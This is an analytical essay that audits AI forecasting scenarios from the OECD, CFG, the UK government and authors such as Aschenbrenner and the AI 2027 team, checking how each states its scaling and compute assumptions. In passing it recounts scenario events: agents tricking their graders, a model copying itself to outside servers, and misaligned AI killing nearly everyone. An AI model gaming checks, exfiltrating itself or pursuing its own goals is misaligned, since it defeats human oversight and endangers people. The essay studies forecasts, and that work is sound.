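The OECD gives the causes in the main text but not in the executive summary, which describes each class only by what AI can do and never uses the words "scaling" or "compute". The summary's closest reference to the causes is a remark that nobody knows how far the recent drivers of progress will continue to work. The first full list of causes comes about a dozen pages later, so anyone who borrows the four classes from the summary will leave out the conditions attached to them.

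It is also unclear whether Progress Continues depends on scaling. Its short definition allows rapid progress to come from either larger training runs or new algorithms. Its longer description makes the much stronger assumption that compute and data keep growing at current rates and meet no substantial limit before 2030. According to the OECD's annex on inputs, that growth would allow a training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, drawing about 6 gigawatts. When the OECD's source made that estimate, all US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts.

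The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) handles this better by beginning every scenario with four baseline assumptions, so a minister who reads only the first page will still see what the scenario depends on. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) is the paper version of the scenarios, and CFG's *The future of AI* is the web version. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In Plateau, extra compute stops helping once developers have used up the good text on the internet, AI agents learn to trick the software that marks their work, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose patience. In Big AI, access to compute largely determines who makes progress.

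CFG began with 25 factors and settled on nine to combine, none of which concerns inputs such as compute, data, chips or money. Two concern what AI can do: whether agents are economically useful, and whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The other seven cover safeguards, competition and treaties. The team considered chip supply, a global recession and the "data wall" (the point at which good text runs out), but classed them as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly because they affect the other factors.

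This avoids double counting, since a data wall would probably prevent automated AI research. But it also meant that the method didn't have to cover combinations such as scarce chips with fast automated research. In the UK government's 2023 scenario set, by contrast, a chip shortage leads to a breakthrough. CFG could bring the inputs back only when writing the stories, and did so most fully in Plateau.

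### How low the floor goes

In the Progress Stalls class of scenarios, the best AI of mid-2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues use nine capability indicators, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and the leading systems of 2030 score the same. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles once and then stops growing. For software tasks, it rises from 137 minutes to about four and a half hours.

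The UK's second edition came out four months later, and its slowest scenarios assume much more progress than the OECD's. GO-Science groups its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. None is equivalent to the OECD's stall, because even the slow scenarios include progress until after 2028. A department that wants to know whether its plan would work with roughly the AI of 2025 can test it against the OECD's scenarios but not the UK's.

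However, the OECD's floor was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. The paper's evidence stops in October 2025, and by February METR put the best time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. METR had changed its task set in between, which raised its estimate for GPT-5, the OECD's starting point, by 55%. Adjusting for this change raises the OECD's floor to about seven hours, still well below 12. Read literally, the Progress Stalls scenario had already become impossible, as had the UK's AI Disappoints scenario.

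Moving the date of the stall would easily fix this. Hobbs and colleagues note that their trajectories could occur on other timescales, for example with AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. The UK's second edition lacks this kind of early slowdown, but the OECD gives it only one sentence.

AI progresses least in A Bright Winter, one of two endings to CFG's Plateau scenario. A fictional company, FrontierAI, trains a model in 2027 with five times the compute of any public model and gets only modest gains. Funding collapses, and by 2029 AI is cheap, widespread and not much more capable. In Plateau's other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the same training run succeeds and hackers are soon using agents based on the breakthrough. AI stays on a plateau in only one of CFG's ten endings, a smaller share than the one in five that counting scenarios would suggest.

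CFG finished its text in April 2025, and its gradual scenarios have quickly become dated. In one ending of Big AI, agents can handle projects of several hours by the end of 2027, with frequent guidance. METR's 12-hour figure suggests that software agents reached that level almost two years before that date, although METR's tasks are cleaner than most office projects.

### How the OECD calculated task lengths

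The OECD's annex on trends gives each class a number. Hobbs and colleagues took METR's estimates of the length of task AI could complete in 2025 with a 50% success rate, and of how quickly that length was doubling, and applied a different rule to them for each class. The last column of the table converts the results into full-time work, at 40 hours a week or about 170 hours a month.

| Class | Rule for software tasks | OECD figure for mid-2030 | In full-time work |
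|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops after one more doubling | 4 hours | Half a day |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | Just over a week |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | More than three months |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month | More than four months |

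The conversion matters because the OECD counts 24 hours in a day. It doubles its starting figure of 741 minutes for science questions to get 24.7 hours, which it lists as one day. Its month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. But METR counts the hours a person spends working, so a day of work is much shorter than 24 hours. In describing Progress Continues, the OECD says AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person roughly a month, though its own extrapolation for software implies tasks more than three times as long. A planner who reads "24 days" as working days will seriously underestimate how long the scenario's tasks are.

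The annex also contains an error that people could easily copy. One sentence gives the length of software tasks GPT-5 can complete as 217 minutes, but a table a page later gives 137. The first figure is probably a misreading of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The scenarios use the correct figure.

For every class except the stall, the rule can be written as

$$T_n = 7\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})$$

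where $T_n$ is the number of months that $n$ doublings take and $r$ is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. In Progress Continues, $r = 1$, and eight doublings take 56 months. In Progress Slows, $r = 1.3$. Four doublings then take 43 months and five take 63, so AI completes between four and five by mid-2030.

In Progress Accelerates, $r = 0.9$, and the sum never exceeds

$$\frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

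however many doublings there are. Taken literally, AI could complete tasks of any length by the summer of 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this absurdity by ending the curve at one month, beyond which they no longer trust the measure. They also admit that 10% is "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the same scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034. The date at which AI matches people at most mental work therefore moves by seven years, depending on a number for which nobody has much evidence.

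The uncertainty is greater for ordinary office work. The OECD ran the same calculation for seven kinds of task, with doubling times from two and a half months for science questions to 20 months for driving. For using a computer to achieve a goal, AI could initially handle tasks of 1.8 minutes, and that length was doubling every four months. By 2030 that gives 3 minutes in Progress Stalls, 3 hours in Progress Slows and more than a month in the other two classes. Labour ministries probably care more about these figures than the ones for software, but the OECD warns that they are based on less data.

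These rules do not include compute. The OECD discusses compute and task lengths in consecutive annexes and hardly connects them. It expects growth in the compute for reasoning training to slow from tenfold a year to about fourfold from 2026, but its Progress Continues scenario keeps the old doubling times for task length until 2030. This is defensible for software, where the average doubling time of seven months covers several years before reasoning models existed. It is riskier for computer use, where the trend is short and a burst of reasoning training may explain much of it.

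In the annex on task lengths, Hobbs and colleagues mention inputs only in passing, saying that limits such as energy could make the current pace less likely after 2030. The OECD's paper does not cover what would happen if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold.

### Compute figures that do not match the stories

CFG does give a rate for each scenario, in an appendix to its methods page. It starts from Grok 3, which took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and treats it as the largest run of 2024. Each scenario has a growth rate for the first year and a multiplier that lowers the rate over time. The appendix does not show the arithmetic, so the last column assumes that each year's growth is the previous year's times the multiplier.

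| Scenario | Growth in the first year | Multiplier | Total growth by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5-fold | 0.7 | 5-fold |
| Big AI | 3-fold | 0.8 | 14-fold |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | 0.85 | 21-fold |
| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | 0.875 | 23-fold |
| Take-off | 3.5-fold | 0.9 | 31-fold |

All these rates are below the recent trend, which the Centre for Future Generations puts at four- to fivefold a year in its commentary on the scenarios. Growth in compute therefore slows in every scenario, even the one in which AI becomes superintelligent. CFG gives sensible reasons, including power supply, chip packaging and delays in moving data between machines. Scenario sets rarely assume less scaling than their readers would expect, and few readers will notice that this one does, because the assumption is in an appendix.

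The Centre for Future Generations gives a different figure in its baseline assumptions for the Take-off story, where training compute grows more than fivefold a year. That would be at least 125-fold growth by the end of 2027, four times the total in the table. Six years of fivefold growth from Grok 3 would produce a run of about 7 × 10³⁰ operations in 2030, roughly 70 times what CFG, citing Epoch AI, treats as the upper limit for that year. The 3.5-fold rate is much more plausible, but with it the rapid progress in Take-off has to come mainly from better algorithms, so the efficiency assumption is the one to question.

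Plateau has a smaller mismatch in the same direction. In the story, the largest public models of mid-2026 have used well over 10²⁷ operations, and FrontierAI's run in 2027 uses five times more than any of them. That is at least 11 times Grok 3, about double the figure in the table. CFG lists several departures from its rates, but this run is not among them. It also asks readers to compare the scenarios instead of relying on any single number. That is reasonable for most of the set, but a reader who compares Take-off with the others still has to choose between Take-off's two rates.

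On either figure, compute in Plateau keeps growing for a while after its benefits have faded, because the data centres are already funded and under construction when the downturn comes.

### Whether every future is disruptive

The OECD offers almost no policy advice beyond preparing for the full range of futures, so its conclusions would hold even if scaling failed. CFG draws stronger conclusions. One of its five key takeaways is that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because existing AI is enough to transform society as it spreads.

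This claim does not need the continuation premise. If AI had stopped improving in April 2025, when CFG finished its text, the claim would depend entirely on what people did with the models they already had, as CFG intends.

The evidence for this claim is thinner than the wording suggests. In its commentary, the Centre for Future Generations cites the language-learning company Duolingo, which told teams to show that AI could not do a job before hiring anyone. It also cites tests in which AI outperformed doctors at diagnosis, strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, and US controls on exporting chips to China. Duolingo's hiring policy is only an announcement, and good results in diagnostic tests do not mean hospitals have changed. The export controls are a poor example of what existing AI can do, because they make much more sense if the US government expects future AI to be more powerful.

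CFG's slowest ending, A Bright Winter, also fits the claim badly. In it, most people have time to adapt, artists work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it, and by 2029 society treats it as one more tool. Investors lose a great deal of money and cybercrime rises, but a ministry might well still call this business as usual, a term CFG does not define.

CFG's selection method weakens the claim further. CFG discarded combinations that seemed irrelevant to policymakers as well as those that seemed implausible. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and said this was "not because it is unlikely". This filter is a good way to find futures worth preparing for, but it also removes non-disruptive ones, so their absence from the final set is not evidence that they are improbable. CFG decided not to give likelihoods,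 yet the heading of this takeaway calls non-disruptive scenarios unlikely.

Another takeaway, that AI may concentrate power on an unprecedented scale, does depend on scaling. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate partly because training a leading model costs billions, but in A Bright Winter, small models run on phones and people feel that AI belongs to everyone. A European government considering whether to pay for its own large data centres should therefore treat the concentration of power as an outcome of only some of the scenarios.

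### Speed without a cause

The World Economic Forum built its four futures for jobs by crossing two uncertainties: how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it. The first axis runs from incremental to exponential progress, so it has no place for AI that stops improving. "Exponential" is also vague because it doesn't specify a rate. All seven of the OECD's trends are exponential, including the one for driving, which doubles only every 20 months.

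An employer using these futures also needs to know what is holding AI back, because the slow end of the Forum's axis includes futures that call for opposite decisions. If chips are scarce, AI services could become expensive, and a company that has replaced its clerks with agents might regret it. If current methods have reached a ceiling, competitors will catch up with the leaders and prices will probably fall, so the same company could do well.

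### Shared experts and shared sources

These sets have different publishers but are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the OECD paper's first two authors, also gave feedback on CFG's scenarios. So did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and a researcher from Epoch AI. CFG took its annual upper limits on compute from the AI Futures Project and its limit for 2030 from Epoch AI. The OECD's claim that compute can keep growing until 2030 relies on the same Epoch AI analysis.

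The OECD's set is also closely tied to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's writing team for discussions and input, and Bengio was one of the nine experts they interviewed. If the two publications describe the same range of futures, their agreement is only weak confirmation of that range.

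The OECD chose those nine for their knowledge of computer science and robotics, so they are better placed to judge whether current methods will keep working than whether anyone will pay for the chips. They thought a wide range of performance was plausible, but most of the levels they expected fell in Progress Slows or Progress Continues. The OECD assigns no probabilities, but readers will probably take these expectations as a hint about which classes to plan for first.

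### The marks

The Forum's two axes do not settle which of the five claims hold, so the table covers only the other two sets.

| Claim | OECD | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Varied, from 2025: compute, data or money may run short in Progress Stalls | Varied, from 2026: investors withdraw in Plateau |
| Inputs keep buying capability | Varied, from 2025: larger models or more reasoning training may stop helping | Varied, from 2026: extra compute hardly helps in Plateau |
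| The same methods carry progress | Varied, from 2025: current training methods reach a ceiling in Progress Stalls | Varied, from 2026: progress in one ending of Plateau resumes with a new training method |
| Efficiency gains go on | Varied, from 2025: new algorithms bring only gradual gains in Progress Slows | Stated as fixed in the main text: developers keep shrinking models even in Plateau |
| Nobody halts it | Varied, from 2025: government policy may cause the stall | Varied, from 2028: governments restrict AI in Diplomacy |

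CFG's third mark is debatable because FrontierAI succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem by combining far more compute with a new way of training, and the story doesn't make clear which made the difference. CFG's last mark is for a pause that comes late. The first pause in Diplomacy is in early 2028, after an AI model copies itself to outside servers, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

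The OECD's five identical marks show a weakness in the recording scale. A claim counts as varied if it fails in one scenario, even if that scenario only lists the failure among several possible causes of a stall. An auditor should also record whether each failure has its own scenario. The OECD has only one general stall scenario, so a planner would have to write separate versions for a chip shortage, a ceiling on current methods and a government ban.

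## Worked audit: "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and other narratives from the AI safety community

The two best-known narratives about rapid AI progress mostly state their assumption that scaling will continue, though critics often accuse such narratives of leaving it unstated. Leopold Aschenbrenner openly bases *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) on that premise and says when he expects it to stop holding. The AI Futures Project gives the growth rates behind *AI 2027* (April 2025) in supplements, along with conditions that someone who reads only the story could miss. The bigger problem is that neither text follows a future in which progress slows before AI can do the work of AI researchers.

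In its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project mentions that people accuse it of relying too heavily on straight lines, and replies that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start.

### Counting factors of ten

In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "From GPT-4 to AGI", Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and asks whether the next four years will add as many. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027.

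| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3,000- to 10,000-fold | 100-fold very likely, 1,000-fold plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10- to 100-fold | 10- to 1,000-fold, best guess 100-fold |
| Both combined | 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude | 3 to 6 orders, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

"Situational Awareness" uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps or using a web browser.

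"Situational Awareness" gives a best guess of five orders of magnitude of growth, or 100,000-fold, which is a little higher than its trends imply. It puts growth at half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms, which makes four orders, or 10,000-fold, over four years. Most of the difference disappears if one counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027. Otherwise, reaching five orders requires somebody to build the $100 billion cluster that the paper calls plausible, instead of the smaller one that it calls very likely.

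"Situational Awareness" concedes that unhobbling has no trendline, and critics have objected to measuring it in orders of magnitude at all. The essay leaves unhobbling out of its five orders of magnitude but gives examples of how large the gains can be. On a set of METR's tasks, the same underlying GPT-4 model went from 5% to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and supporting software.

Aschenbrenner's boldest example is giving models more time to think. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which he equates to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of work. In research on the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute at the time of play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth about three of training.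 Aschenbrenner suspected that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make this longer thinking possible. OpenAI released o1 three months later, so this was one of the best predictions in his count, though it came from the part that was hardest to measure.

He also answers the sceptics' point, which Narayanan and Kapoor made in the same month, that scaling laws describe only a model's prediction error. He writes in a footnote that benchmark scores follow smooth trends too, and cites OpenAI's results on coding problems over a millionfold range of compute. That is a fair reply about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that performance follows smooth trends on work without an answer key.

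### Running out of text, then running out of decade

Aschenbrenner covers the shortage of training text in its own section of the main text. A large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion tokens after deduplication, only about twice what Meta had already used for Llama 3. Developers can repeat text, but the gains nearly vanish after about 16 repetitions. He writes that without something new, progress would plateau despite the massive investment, and that there is "a very real chance things stall out".

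He expects developers to find a new way to train models. A language model in training skims a maths textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, tries the problems, fails, and discusses them with friends. Models that practise in a similar way should learn more from the same text. His precedent is AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human experts and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He also cites the optimism of industry insiders, which is weaker evidence because they raise money by promising progress.

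This bet has paid off in mathematics and programming, but it is still open for work that nobody can mark automatically.

In an addendum to the chapter, Aschenbrenner limits the premise to this decade, in which he expects over ten orders of magnitude of progress, with a much slower pace afterwards. He thinks that by 2030 a training cluster may cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, about as much as companies or countries can afford. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, roughly 2% a year. He also expects that by then chip designers will have used up the one-time gains from specialising chips for AI, and most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so.

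If Aschenbrenner is right, AGI will arrive either within about ten years or possibly much later, and a plan that works in one case may be useless in the other. He states both possibilities but describes only the early one in any detail. His tone also makes the later one easy to forget. He writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027" immediately before a paragraph on how large the error bars are.

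### The compute behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding in early 2027 and then its research. About a year after automating coding, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing with China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and things turn out well.

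In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, explained how the team built the story in "AI 2027". They prepared the compute forecast early and used it in the story. They mostly made the forecasts of dates later, and changed little in response because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. When they began, 2027 was roughly the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication his median had moved later, though everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

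The growth rates come from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. He expects chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, so the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027:

$$2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 3.4$$

Compute for the leading company therefore grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years. OpenBrain's training runs grow faster at first, from 10²⁷ operations in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ in March 2027. That is about fivefold a year, which matches Epoch AI's trend.

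So far, spending and power are at least keeping up with the forecast. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to roughly double in 2025, and by Epoch AI's count it tripled. He forecast that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, compared with $30 billion in one of Dean's tables and $40 billion in another. Nobody outside the companies can say whether training runs are keeping up. The largest known run is still half the size of the one OpenBrain finishes in May 2025 in the scenario.

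Dean labels his sections on chip production and on who gets the chips as relatively independent of the story, and the later sections as much more conditional on it. These labels are unusually helpful, but the section on who gets the chips depends on the story more than he says. He explains there that companies buy so many chips because AI developers start to earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and that revenue depends on AI improving roughly as it does in the story. If models improved much less than that in 2026, the compute forecast for 2027 would also fail.

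### What OpenBrain needs after AI takes over the research

Until early 2027, the story in "AI 2027" depends on all five claims: OpenBrain gets more compute each year, that compute produces better AI coders, training current models to carry out long tasks works, algorithms keep improving, and nobody can stop the company.

Once AI does the research, OpenBrain can improve its models without enlarging its training runs. It starts no more large pretraining runs in 2027, and the compute that has gone into its best model only doubles between March and December. In those nine months the model advances from superhuman coding to superintelligence. Nearly all the improvement comes from better algorithms, which AIs discover and use to build AIs that are better at research. If current methods reached a limit, those AIs might invent others.

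OpenBrain still needs chips for experiments, however. Multiplying Dean's estimates of OpenBrain's total compute by the share for each use shows where the chips go:

| Use of OpenBrain's compute | Average in 2026, in H100 chips | Last quarter of 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1.6 million | 3 million | 1.9-fold |
| Research experiments | 240,000 | 5.25 million | 22-fold |
| Running the AI researchers | 160,000 | 900,000 | 5.6-fold |
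| Serving customers | 1.1 million | 1.95 million | 1.7-fold |

Compute for experiments grows more than ten times as much as compute for training. The formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, with its exponent of 0.45 on research compute, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If OpenBrain's experiments had to make do with their 2026 compute, progress at the end of 2027 would be slower by a factor of

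$$22^{0.45} \approx 4$$

A fourfold slowdown would stretch a few months of research into a year or more. The feedback loop would continue, because a thousandfold increase in research labour would still speed up progress about 45-fold with the same chips. A chip shortage would therefore probably delay this part of the story. Only a decision to halt or steeply diminishing returns to research, about which Lifland says he is very uncertain, would stop it.

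That decision matters more after automation than before. OpenBrain's lead over China is a few months, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. A pause as long as each of OpenAI's two in 2026 would hardly affect the first half of the story, but in late 2027 it could shrink OpenBrain's lead considerably.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The supplement on dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), has attracted the most detailed criticism. It estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, defined as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply. Its simpler model extends METR's trend in time horizons. The model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete at that success rate doubles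 every 4.5 months.

The trend could continue steadily or speed up. Lifland gave each possibility 45%, with 10% for a slowdown. If it speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same rule as in the OECD's fastest class of scenarios. Starting from 4.5 months, $n$ doublings then take $T_n$ months:

$$T_n = \frac{4.5\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{1 - 0.9} = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. That is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The steady trend reaches it in 73 months, in the spring of 2031, and the accelerating trend in 37 months, in the spring of 2028. These dates leave out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research before then.

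But $T_n$ never exceeds 45 months, so the accelerating curve reaches every time horizon, however long, by December 2028. Critics objected that current ability therefore has very little effect on the forecast. If the best AI of March 2025 had been 60 times worse, able to manage only 15-second tasks, the forecast would be delayed by 27 months under the steady trend but by less than four months under the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast thus depends little on the data.

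Lifland replied that anyone who starts with a much shorter time horizon should also think acceleration less likely, because the case for it is stronger for long tasks. In May 2025 he changed the model so that acceleration becomes more likely as time horizons grow. The authors also conceded that a graph they had posted on social media did not represent the model's typical path, and they dropped one of their arguments for acceleration.

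The reply fixes the oddity, but the dates still depend on a belief about the distant end of the curve. Lifland told Filan that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. This is a good argument that acceleration will happen, but it doesn't establish when. Filan asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 instead of 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. He had set the numbers mostly by intuition about how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one, and partly by checking them against past data.

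### How the forecasts have changed

The May 2025 revision moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler model. In the second model, which estimates how long AI will take to get from a research benchmark to real engineering work, the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change in both models was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research. Lifland credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes.

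In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error in the second model. In their worked example, AI should have been speeding up progress 1.87-fold at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06-fold. The error had moved the median about nine months earlier. They added a warning that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and released a replacement model.

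Each correction made the dates later, but in May 2025 the most likely year in the simpler model was still 2027. The model's 80% interval ran from April 2026 to 2052, and a distribution that wide can peak in 2027 and have its median in 2029.

The new model handles the premise much better. The old one had time horizons double at set dates, with growth in compute left implicit in the trend. Lifland now ties time horizons to effective compute. He told Filan that if AGI does not arrive soon, growth in the inputs will slow a lot within a few years, because neither investment nor the number of researchers can keep growing at the current rate. However, he now gives acceleration a probability of about 90%, up from 45%.

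The original second model already included some of this. It halves the growth of compute from 2029 and the human contribution to research from about 2028 if nobody has built a superhuman coder by then. Dean adds that factories will run into limits on silicon wafers after 2027, which would cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. None of these slowdowns appears in the story, because they all begin after its crucial year.

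Lifland and Jurkovic attach further conditions to their headline chart. They assume no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by a government or by the companies themselves. They also give overall forecasts that allow for geopolitics, the economy and other factors outside the models, and the difference between the two forecasts is a rough measure of how much those factors matter:

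| Forecaster | Second model, April 2025 | Overall forecast, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2032 | 2033 |

So even when the story came out, none of these forecasters had an overall median as early as 2027. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the supplement, explained its doubts in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. It pointed out that even a simple coding project involves deciding which approach to try first and how to divide the work among a team of AI agents. It also warned that a forecaster who works inside a model finds it hard to consider every factor.

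### Forethought's 500-fold comparison

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, make a related argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They write that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total mental labour grows more than 500 times faster. They think this will probably continue until AI surpasses people and beyond, so they expect technological progress to speed up enormously once AI contributes as much research as people do.

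The figure of 500 comes from comparing growth in AI labour, about 25-fold a year, with growth in human research, 4% a year. The 25-fold rate is the product of growth in training compute, inference compute and efficiency. Comparing doubling times instead gives a ratio closer to 80, which is still enormous, since AI labour doubles about every 2.6 months at these rates and human research about every 18 years.

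The more serious objection is that the three trends depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for chips, so all three could slow at once. Critics have also questioned the comparison itself, because it counts better computers as extra AI labour but ignores how much they help human researchers. They also find the evidence for a software feedback loop thin, because it comes from four narrow fields, including computer vision and programs that solve logic puzzles, and the data for one of those fields cover only four years.

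One of the paper's authors largely accepted the first point, agreeing that nobody can simply assume scaling trends will continue. He said in 2025 that short timelines looked less likely to him than they had six months or a year earlier. But he argued that the trend in training compute had already lasted for about eight orders of magnitude since the transformer, and that somebody who knew only this should expect it to last for a good many more, though not for any particular number. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at about 40%, and denied that the paper predicts AI will be better than people at everything by 2030.

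This is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but the last eight orders of magnitude of growth in compute cost much less than the next eight would. At current prices, scaling up a $1 billion training run by another eight orders of magnitude would cost $100 quadrillion, so the forecast depends heavily on how fast chips and algorithms improve.

### Where the conditions are, and who repeats them

In the recording scale, the marks for Aschenbrenner cover his first chapter, which contains the forecast.

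| Claim | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Stated as fixed in the main text, until about 2030 | Stated as fixed in the main text: 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027 |
| Inputs keep buying capability | Stated as fixed in the main text: models reliably improve with each factor of ten | Stated in an annex: the timelines supplement extends METR's trend |
| The same methods carry progress | Stated as fixed in the main text, as a bet that developers will get past the shortage of text | Implied: the supplement extends a trend that current methods produced |
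| Efficiency gains go on | Stated as fixed in the main text: half an order of magnitude a year | Stated as fixed in the main text: AI speeds up software progress from 2026 |
| Nobody halts it | Absent: regulation may slow the use of AI, with no mention of its development | Stated in an annex: a condition on the supplement's headline chart |

The last mark for *AI 2027* is arguable, since OpenBrain does slow down in one ending. But it slows for only a few months, after AI has automated research, and still builds superintelligence. The AI Futures Project explains on *Research*, the index page for AI 2027's supplements, that the story relies on key forecasts that "couldn't be fully justified in the main text".

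Retellings vary in how many of the conditions they keep. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists the shortage of data as one of the main points, straight after the prediction that AI would resemble a co-worker by 2027. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a seminar notice, begins with the summary from the top of Aschenbrenner's chapter, which gives the rates for compute and algorithms but leaves out the shortage of data. Aschenbrenner himself had omitted that condition from the paragraph people were most likely to copy.

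Policy writers have also borrowed from *AI 2027*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on Dean's work, and it properly credits him and points readers to his assumptions. But it extends the forecast to 2031, while Dean's ends in December 2027, just before he expects wafer limits to slow growth. Anyone who uses his growth rates for later years has to account for those limits, especially when arguing for buying European data centres.

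### The missing future

Lifland told Filan that he and his colleagues tried for a while to write an ending in which the world slows down for much longer than a few months. They gave up because they could not make the geopolitics realistic, which they found informative. The finished story has two endings. Both have superintelligence by 2028, and they differ over whether it does what people want.

He also described a trap for anyone who writes a single path. Suppose that some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The likeliest outcome in any given month is that it does not happen, so a writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome leaves it out for good. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, however, the chance of getting through without it is only

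$$0.97^{33} \approx 37\%$$

Lifland was referring to wild events, which the team might have included more of. The same arithmetic applies to a blockade of Taiwan, a collapse in investment or a court order against a developer. Even if a scenario without interruptions follows the most plausible path at every step, the whole scenario can still be less likely than not.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* offers the kind of alternative that *AI 2027* lacks. It sets a slow scenario beside a fast one and lists signs that would show which one the world is following. In the slow scenario, the simple scaling of data and model size that drove progress from 2018 to 2023 sputters out, although new and better models still appear. Even this scenario excludes a war or a deliberate pause, so it covers a failure of methods better than a halt in development. Still, a reader in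 2026 can check the signs and change a plan, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* can only notice that events are running late.

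## Stating the premise openly and putting numbers on it

To state openly the premise that scaling continues, an author has to list the claims a scenario depends on and give, for each one, the rate it assumes, how long it has to hold, the evidence for it, and what follows if it fails. Most scenario sets include only part of this. For example, GO-Science assumes exponential growth in AI chips without giving a rate, and the OECD gives rates for task lengths without accounting for compute.

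### A projection that declares its condition

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI largely states its scaling premise openly and puts numbers on it. It begins the executive summary by asking what will happen if current scaling trends last until 2030, before making any predictions. It assumes that training compute will grow four- to fivefold a year, citing a trend that goes back to 2010. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI then works out what else would have to grow.

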